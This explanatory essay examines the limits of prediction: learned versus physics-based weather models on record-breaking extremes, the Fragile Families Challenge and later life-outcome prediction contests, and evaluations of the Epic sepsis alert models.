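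Physics-based models can also be wrong about the limit. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one cloud moved, so every estimate relies on some model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the accepted picture of error growth comes almost entirely from numerical simulations with known flaws, and that a learned model is not necessarily wrong when its results differ from theirs. On this question, though, physics-based models deserve more trust because they simulate, or at least approximate, the storms in which small errors grow, while the learned models' training data lacked most of that process. The best estimate of the limit for the large-scale flow is still roughly two to three weeks, but Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts make it less certain than before.

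Selz and Craig see no sign that the fault harms everyday forecasts at present, because the errors in today's analyses are large and learned models handle large errors realistically. They suspect exceptions in unusual situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a hurricane turning into a mid-latitude storm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry more about simulations of future climate, extremes that the training data do not contain, and forecasts several weeks ahead, which depend on a realistic spread between runs.

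The fault would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on better weather observations. Pangu-Weather's results imply that every tenfold improvement in the starting state adds the same number of days to the forecast, without limit, whereas in ICON the first tenfold improvement provides most of the possible gain.

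## Weather that breaks records

A learned weather model's training data include nothing more extreme than the record heat, cold and wind of the years they cover. Weather that breaks those records falls outside that range, where shift error is most likely. A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record, so if it forecasts record-breaking weather better from much the same observations, some of the learned model's error was avoidable. In April 2026, a large comparison found that physics-based models forecast such weather better than learned models did. Two more comparisons in October found the opposite for heat and left the result for wind in doubt.

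### Where the ranking reverses

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Any later value that exceeded these extremes counted as a record, so an unusually mild January could set a heat record. Over land in 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

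The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi (from Shanghai), with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days, so chaos cannot explain it. The same reversal appeared in 2018.

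The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the local maximum in the training data. HRES had a much smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolating beyond the range of their training examples.

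### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days that turned out extreme rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and on certain days the best available information implies a normal distribution for the next day's temperature, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 2. An honest forecaster who must give one number says 38, and an alarmist says 41. Over all such cases, the honest forecaster's root-mean-square error is 2 degrees and the alarmist's is 3.6. The temperature breaks the record in about one in six of these cases. In those cases alone, the honest forecaster's error is 3.2 degrees and the alarmist's is 0.9.

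The growing shortfall appears here too. The honest forecast is on average 3.1 degrees too low on days above 40 and 4.7 degrees too low on days above 42. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result. Let μ be the average outcome Z given everything the forecaster knows, and let u be a threshold that Z may or may not exceed. Then

μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0,

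and raising u makes the difference more negative or leaves it unchanged. A shortfall that grows with the record margin is therefore no proof of a ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues took precautions against the dilemma. They reported errors on all days and counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting cases this way gives no advantage to a model that predicts records too often. HRES was still more accurate, though the sample was much smaller and they ran the check only for this pair. Unfamiliar weather cannot fully explain the operational GraphCast's errors, because its fine-tuning data covered 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year.

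### An average against a single run

A more basic objection is that the two kinds of forecast estimate different things. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimise average error, so they forecast roughly the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which may overshoot. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging increases the error of physics-based forecasts on records too. It compares HRES with the mean of the European centre's own physics-based ensemble. When heat records occurred, HRES was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80 percent of cases, and its error was much lower.

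The choice of reference data also affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice in their main comparison and scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring every model against both. These are the errors two days ahead on the records that ERA5 contains, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind:

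| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Under the usual practice of scoring models against different references, GraphCast's error for heat is 1.42 and HRES's is 0.87, so HRES does better. When every model is scored against ERA5, HRES ranks last. Zhang and colleagues also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's analysis, and HRES again did better, but a model has an advantage when the reference shares its biases.

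HRES leads on wind records whether forecasts are compared with ERA5 or with HRES's own analysis, but this lead depends on selecting records that occurred. When GraphCast and HRES both predicted a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, and their errors were nearly equal against HRES's analysis.

### Learned ensembles on records

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single run, because each ensemble gives a probability of a record, and the Brier score can measure the accuracy of those probabilities over all days. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to struggle as well, since these models learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on the heat of 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat (lower is better) were 24 and 21 percent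 lower than the European physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

These figures treat HRES's analysis as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for that year and HRES's analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against those readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, and more than 60 percent were hotter than every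 forecast in the physics-based one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four learned ensembles on cold and wind. Their main score compares the probabilities forecast for values beyond the record with what happened, and it penalises false alarms. When scored against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Three also did so on wind records, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29 percent worse at two days. For wind far beyond the record, two of those three no longer beat the physics-based ensemble at ten days.

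Much of the gain on heat came from days when no record was set. These days accounted for about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasts two days ahead. When records were set, those forecasts were 3 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble's by a related score. Fewer false alarms are an improvement, but they are of limited use to a city that needs warning of an actual heatwave.

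For heat, then, the comparison now shows avoidable error mainly in the physics-based ensemble. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, still finds that physics-based models forecast records better. But almost all the record tests it found used models that predict a mean, and it excluded preprints. Learned ensembles have also done well on storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a test on 178 tropical cyclones, two operational learned ensembles improved on the European ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally.

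### Training without strong cyclones

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar weather, because the models differ in many other ways. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, isolated it by retraining one model, FourCastNet, on altered data. They removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, a threshold that roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained a second version on the full data and a third on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

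The test used 20 later storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The versions trained with strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version trained without them, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Removing data at random did almost no harm, so the extra error is shift error, and strong cyclones in the training data would have prevented most of it.

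The forecasts contained no sign of the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran the models from all five trainings with 51 slightly different starting states. Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour within a day, but all 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones showed it weakening at first and never becoming more than a moderate storm. That version performed as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the failure either.

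The experiment is severe, since real training data do contain Category 5 storms. FourCastNet is also an early model. The rainfall generator in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It was trained without 96 extreme storm episodes, including Hurricane Harvey, and still produced storms beyond the limit of its training data. But its developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict that one was coming.

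### Dubai and borrowing from elsewhere

FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from its training data. Trained without those in the western Pacific, it still predicted some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from storms in other oceans. Deep lows outside the tropics, which were in all the training sets, did not help. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

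This kind of borrowing may explain a learned model's best-known success in forecasting record-breaking weather. Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain on April 16, 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, the average over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33. GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead and 41 eight days ahead, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They found many storms of the same type with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and argue that GraphCast learned from those, which they call "translocation". They did not retrain GraphCast without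 those storms, so this explanation remains an inference for Dubai.

The European centre's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain fairly well, so the case is not evidence that learned models are better. But it does show that weather can break a local record and still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell, so many of their 162,751 heat records may have had precedents elsewhere.

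Learned models also underpredict extremes that fall within the range of their training data. GraphCast's training data included a storm outside the tropics that brought 126 millimetres of precipitation in 12 hours. The five wettest such storms of 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 millimetres, but its five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing, a learning error that arises because networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones. Some of the shortfall may not reflect any error in the model, because choosing the wettest storms brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

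### Models that miss the same records

Using several learned models can catch more record-breaking weather than using one, if the models miss different records. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' rerun, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi missed 66, 63 and 62 percent of ERA5's heat records two days ahead. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 26 percent of the records. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, all three would miss 62 percent, and using three models would catch few more records than using one.

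Zhang and colleagues found that the three models' predictions of whether a record would be broken were positively correlated. They infer that the models tend to fail on the same events, possibly because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since accurate models would also make similar predictions. Hurricane Lee is clearer evidence, because five separately trained networks made the same wrong prediction when the same storms were missing from all their training data.

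A physics-based model is a better check because its errors have different causes, although it is not fully independent. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models generally get their training data and starting conditions from physics-based systems, so a fault in those systems can cause errors in both kinds of model. Still, their errors often differ usefully. According to Messori and colleagues, when a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, learned models predicted its timing better three to four days ahead, while detailed physics-based models came closer to the record temperature drop.

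Their review found some of the largest and most consistent gains in systems that combine learned and physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400-millimetre rainfall three days ahead with weather data at its borders from the GFS, and 8.5 days ahead with data from Pangu-Weather. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimates the strength of bands of strong low-level wind and the European physics-based model overestimates it, so combining the forecasts cancels part of the error.

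## How children's lives turn out

To find out how predictable people's lives are, researchers have to try predicting them. They have no equations for simulating a childhood twice and watching the two copies drift apart, as weather researchers can do with the atmosphere. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams used the same detailed records of American families to predict how the children and their parents would be doing when the children were 15. None of the teams predicted this accurately, and researchers still disagree about how much of the error was avoidable. One possible cause was the small number of families, and several groups have since largely removed that problem by training models on the registers of whole countries.

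### One set of records, 160 teams

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Its researchers interviewed the parents when each child was born and the families again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned the children and their teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes.

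Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) turned the study into a contest, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave the teams records of 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year, with 12,942 variables for each family, but left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. They also released six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families, and the teams had to predict the same outcomes for other families. The outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's "grit" or perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, a layoff of the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training.

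The organisers kept the test outcomes secret, so no team could fit its model to them. They also divided the families into groups that were as alike as possible, which kept shift error out of the test. An agency that trains a model on one generation of children and uses it on the next is not protected from shift error in this way.

The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, ȳ is the average among the training families, and the sums run over the test families. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a model can do worse than that. Even the forecaster with the barometer in the rain example, who states the true chances, scores only 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

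*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best scores: 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, 0.06 for grit, about 0.05 for eviction and for job training, and 0.03 for layoff. These scores are slightly too high, because the organisers picked the best of 160 entries using the same families that they used to score them. For GPA, which runs from 1 to 4, predicting the average for every child gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.65 points, and the winning model reduced that to about 0.59.

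The organisers also built a simple benchmark, an ordinary regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The benchmark beat many of the entries and came close to the best ones. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* (2025) gives both R² scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes:

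| Outcome | Share of training families | Four-variable benchmark | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Layoff | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 |

### Everyone missed the same children

The teams used very different methods, from regressions with a few hand-picked variables to neural networks and large collections of decision trees, yet their predictions were similar. For every outcome, the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Averaging the predictions hardly improved accuracy. The error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the technique. All the teams predicted well for children with grades near the average and badly for the few with unusually high or low grades.

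The methods tended to miss the same children, which suggests that most of the error did not come from flaws in individual methods. If each method had failed for its own reasons, they would have missed different children, and averaging their predictions would have cancelled part of the error. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that this consistency made him doubt that any approach would do substantially better on the same data and task.

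This doesn't show that the error was irreducible. The records may have contained nothing to distinguish a child who would get a 1.5 from others who would average 3, or they may have contained the distinction but covered too few families for any method to find it. In either case, a sensible method predicts something near the average, so all sensible methods miss the same unusual children. Five separately trained weather networks were wrong about Hurricane Lee in the same way because of a gap in their shared training data.

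Many entries certainly had learning error. Some fitted the training families almost perfectly and then scored close to 0 on the test families. The teams had grades for only 1,165 training children. In ordinary linear regression, estimating p coefficients from n cases adds roughly p/(n − p) times the irreducible error. With 1,165 children, that is 0.3 percent for four variables and 21 percent for 200, so the extra 196 variables would have to explain about a fifth of the remaining variation to offset the error they add. Modern methods reduce this added error by shrinking weak coefficients towards zero, but they also lose most of any predictive information those variables contained.

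One model in the contest explained 19 percent of the variation in grades, so at most about 81 percent was unpredictable from those records, and the true share could be much smaller. Sara McLanahan, who had led the Fragile Families study since the 1990s, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

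### Interviews with 40 families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 families from the study to look for missing variables. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview knew neither the prediction nor the grade.

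Lundberg and colleagues divide the error as in the rain example, but they use the average grade of children who match on all 12,942 variables instead of the true chance of rain. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error.

The first is events that happen after the last measurement. Bella had a happy childhood with married parents in steady jobs, and the model predicted a GPA of 3.06. After she turned 9, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella, left largely to herself, began to struggle at school. Her GPA at 15 was 1.50. Such events can also be small. Charles attended an online school. During the one term the survey asked about, he did his lessons in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

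The survey did not cover some facts about children's lives before age 9. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but Lola kept going to school because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning. Her grandparents provided an address in a better school district and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, who got 3.75.

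The survey recorded other facts too coarsely. At 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children whose relationship with their mother was merely distant. It predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

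No family's story can illustrate learning error, because nobody in the family knows the average grade of children with the same record. Lundberg and colleagues attribute learning error to three features of the task: many variables, few cases and little expert knowledge to narrow the search. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and rule out effects that involve more than two at once, that would still leave 1,000 single effects and 499,500 pairwise effects to estimate from about a thousand children.

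As with extra weather measurements, asking more questions, for example about neighbours and grandparents, would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error unless the study also recruited more families. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would have helped much. The people who mattered differed from child to child, and included Lola's neighbour and a landlord who built a home gym for one boy.

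The interviews make these sources of error believable but can't measure them. The model missed Bella's grade by 1.56 points. If children with her record average 3.06, as the model predicted, the whole miss was irreducible. If they average 2.6, 0.46 points of it were the model's error, but her father's death would seem to explain the miss equally well. In hindsight, almost any family can find a reason for a surprising grade, and 40 families are too few to show how often children lose a parent and keep their grades up.

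### The reply of Yan and Rahal

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling error "irreducible" without naming the information set. They worry that calling an outcome unpredictable will discourage policies that use forecasts to prevent harm. They break the error in a single prediction into four parts:

- the gap between the model and the true relationship
- the effect on the model of a badly defined or badly recorded outcome
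- the effect of missing or badly recorded inputs
- ε, the randomness that would remain even with perfect inputs and the true relationship.

In Yan and Rahal's scheme, only ε is irreducible. The error from missing Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's home life is reducible, since a better survey could have recorded them. Part of Charles's error comes from how the outcome was measured, because an average over several terms would have been closer to his usual performance. To know how predictable something is, a researcher would have to know that the first three parts of the error were zero. Nobody can know that, so Yan and Rahal conclude that no study can find the limit on predictive accuracy.

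There is some evidence that new kinds of information help. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used data on British people born in 1958, including essays they had written as children. The language models did about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The essays contain rich information that a conventional survey analysis would ignore. But an essay is also a sample of the writer's ability, so predicting cognition from it is closer to direct measurement than predicting grades from survey answers about home life six years earlier.

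Yan and Rahal's argument contradicts very little of the original claim as written. Salganik and colleagues wrote that their result applied to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error as a property of the task and say that changing the task can reduce it, so the two sides agree on the logic. Yan and Rahal's argument does count against a broader conclusion that readers may draw from the Challenge, that lives are inherently unpredictable. It also weakens Lundberg and colleagues' expectation that low accuracy will be the norm for predictions from long-running surveys, although they call this speculation.

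Even if no study can show that an outcome is unpredictable, none so far shows that it will become predictable, so Yan and Rahal's remark that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict" is as speculative as the view they criticise. Their ε is also of little use to anyone who has to make a decision. They open with Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows the position of everything in the universe and for which ε is zero even for a coin toss. A social worker with a nine-year-old's file needs to know how much uncertainty remains given that file, or one she could realistically obtain. To predict Bella's outcome, the file would have had to show that her father was going to die.

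Researchers can also estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy without relying on failed predictions, if they understand the process that produces the chance. Meteorologists do this by measuring how fast small errors grow. It is possible for births but not for school grades.

### From 4,000 families to whole populations

In 2024 Elizaveta Sivak and Gert Stulp of the University of Groningen ran a contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility). Entrants used data up to 2020 to predict which people in the Netherlands, aged 18 to 45 in 2020, would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (PreFer, *The task, goal, and research questions*). One part used official registers of the full Dutch population, with years of records on income, jobs, education, households and partners. The other used the LISS panel, a survey that started in 2007 with about 8,000 people (PreFer, *Data description*). The survey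 also records attitudes and intentions, including whether people want a child, which no register contains.

More than 150 people took part and submitted over 70 models. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) reports that accuracy was modest with both survey and register data, and slightly better with the survey. When the organisers gave the best survey model the best register model's probabilities as an extra input, its accuracy improved only slightly.

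The contest ranked models by the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision P is the share of predicted parents who had a child, recall R is the share of actual parents whom the model identified, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes one of the most ambitious entries, which represented each person's life as a sequence of events, much like the words of a sentence. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, was trained on about 19 million of these sequences and then tuned to predict births. Its F1 score was 0.57. A model gets that score if 100 people have a child and it predicts births for 100 people, 57 of them correctly. The score is well above guessing. If one person in five had a child, for example, predicting a birth for everybody would score 0.33. F1 can't be converted into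 R², so the score can't be compared directly with the Challenge's.

A team of fourteen, including Salganik, tuned a large language model on the register data and won the prize for innovation. Emily Cantrell and Hanzhang Ren won the prize for accuracy on both the survey and the registers. For the survey, they created more training examples from its earlier years, which suggests that the number of cases did matter there.

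Chance in conception and in the survival of the fetus limits how accurately anyone could predict who will have a child. If a model identified exactly who would try for a child, nobody conceived by accident, and 85 percent of those who tried succeeded within the three years, its predictions would have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.92. Sivak and Stulp used an upper limit of this kind and found that the best models fell below it, so biology accounts for only part of the error. People also change their minds, separate or meet someone new, and the models may have missed patterns in the data.

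Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy, and the comparison between the registers and the survey supports them. The registers covered millions more people, but models trained on them did slightly worse, probably because nobody had asked those people whether they wanted a child. Sivak and Stulp add that the results may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes. Yan and Rahal's objection applies here, because the contest tested only two sets of information and a third might do better.

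Researchers in other countries have also trained models on life histories. In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025), Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues turned the records of 6.9 million Swedes into text and used pretrained transformers to predict who would move house. Text works well for job or place categories with many values, and for official codes that change from year to year. In Denmark, the life2vec project trained a transformer on registers covering six million people and found that the order of events in a life helps predict death and other outcomes. *LifeSentence* (2026) starts from a language model instead, so it can learn from surveys much smaller than these registers. The life histories it generates reproduce the higher pay of educated people, the gender pay gap, and mothers' loss of income.

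Reproducing such patterns is much easier than predicting one person's outcome. If two groups of equal size have average incomes that differ by half the standard deviation within each group, a model can learn that gap precisely, but knowing someone's group explains only 6 percent of the variation in income. Lundberg and colleagues likewise note that researchers can estimate group averages well even if individuals within each group vary widely.

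*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extended the test to hundreds of outcomes and found that the models predicted them poorly. The six outcomes in the original Challenge therefore do not seem to have been unusually hard to predict. Together with PreFer, this makes it unlikely that more cases of the same kind would raise accuracy much, at least for births. Nobody has run the equivalent test for school grades, which would mean putting the Fragile Families questions to a million children.

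### Acting on weak predictions

Suppose a city wants to help families who are likely to face eviction, and the best Challenge entry is calibrated. The variance of its forecasts is then R² times the variance of the outcome, or 0.044 × 0.056 = 0.0025, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around an average of 6 percent. Families who were later evicted would have had an average forecast of about 10 percent, compared with just under 6 percent for everyone else. A rule that acted only on forecasts of at least 20 percent would miss at least about half of the evictions, and four out of five families it selected would have kept their homes without help.

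Whether that is good enough depends on the action and on who would otherwise decide. A letter offering advice on rent does little harm to a family that didn't need it, but an investigation by child-protection officers can do a lot. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges with a learned model in American bail decisions could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime. The model can be wrong about many individuals and still achieve this if its predictions of risk are more accurate than the judges'. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats both a simple one and the experts who now make the decision before they adopt it.

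## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers published a thorough evaluation of it in 2021. The researchers found it much less accurate than its developer, the medical-records company Epic Systems, had reported. Epic has since released a better model, and competitors have produced their own. Another problem is that sepsis alerts, unlike weather forecasts, change the outcome they predict, because hospital staff act on them.

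Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4 percent rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other causes. An alert system reads each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes or so, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100, and notifies a nurse or doctor if the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert helps only if it arrives before the staff would have acted without it.

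### The first Epic model

Evaluations of these models mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC can still be badly calibrated.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. A 2021 evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found an AUC of 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics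 in time.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases and leave the AUC unchanged.

Epic and the evaluators had also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the evaluators, objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss sepsis, though he said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Dutta and colleagues mention another outside study that used billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, so the fall to 0.63 may not be mainly shift error from moving to a new hospital.

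### Reading the doctors' suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first Epic model on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the model caught only one case in five. Such an order suggests that somebody already suspected sepsis, and in 85 percent of cases one came before the patient met the criteria.

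A model can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. A program that gives a high score to everyone with a culture order and a low score to everyone else has an AUC of 0.87. Before doctors place the orders, its AUC is 0.5. The order is evidence about the patient, so the program is accurate given the information it has, but the doctor who placed the order learns nothing from the alert. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, which can cause this problem.

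The record also contains less information early in a stay, which explains some of the fall in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so the lack of early information may explain more than half of that loss.

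### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

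Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the revised model's from 0.82 to 0.92, with the revised model ahead at every site. Both versions drew on the same hospitals' records, so a good part of the original's error was avoidable. The revised model also did well on the test that the original had failed. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

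Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. They conclude that its performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. But when they dropped all scores from after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged in Wong and colleagues' study had sepsis. Much of this is because sepsis is rare. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the model flagged 6 percent of patients without sepsis, but there were about 28 of these patients for every one with sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis occurring within the next 12 hours.

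Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual AUC overstates the model's accuracy. They ran the revised model silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without retraining it locally. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, that was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a period that hospital staff can't identify in advance. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

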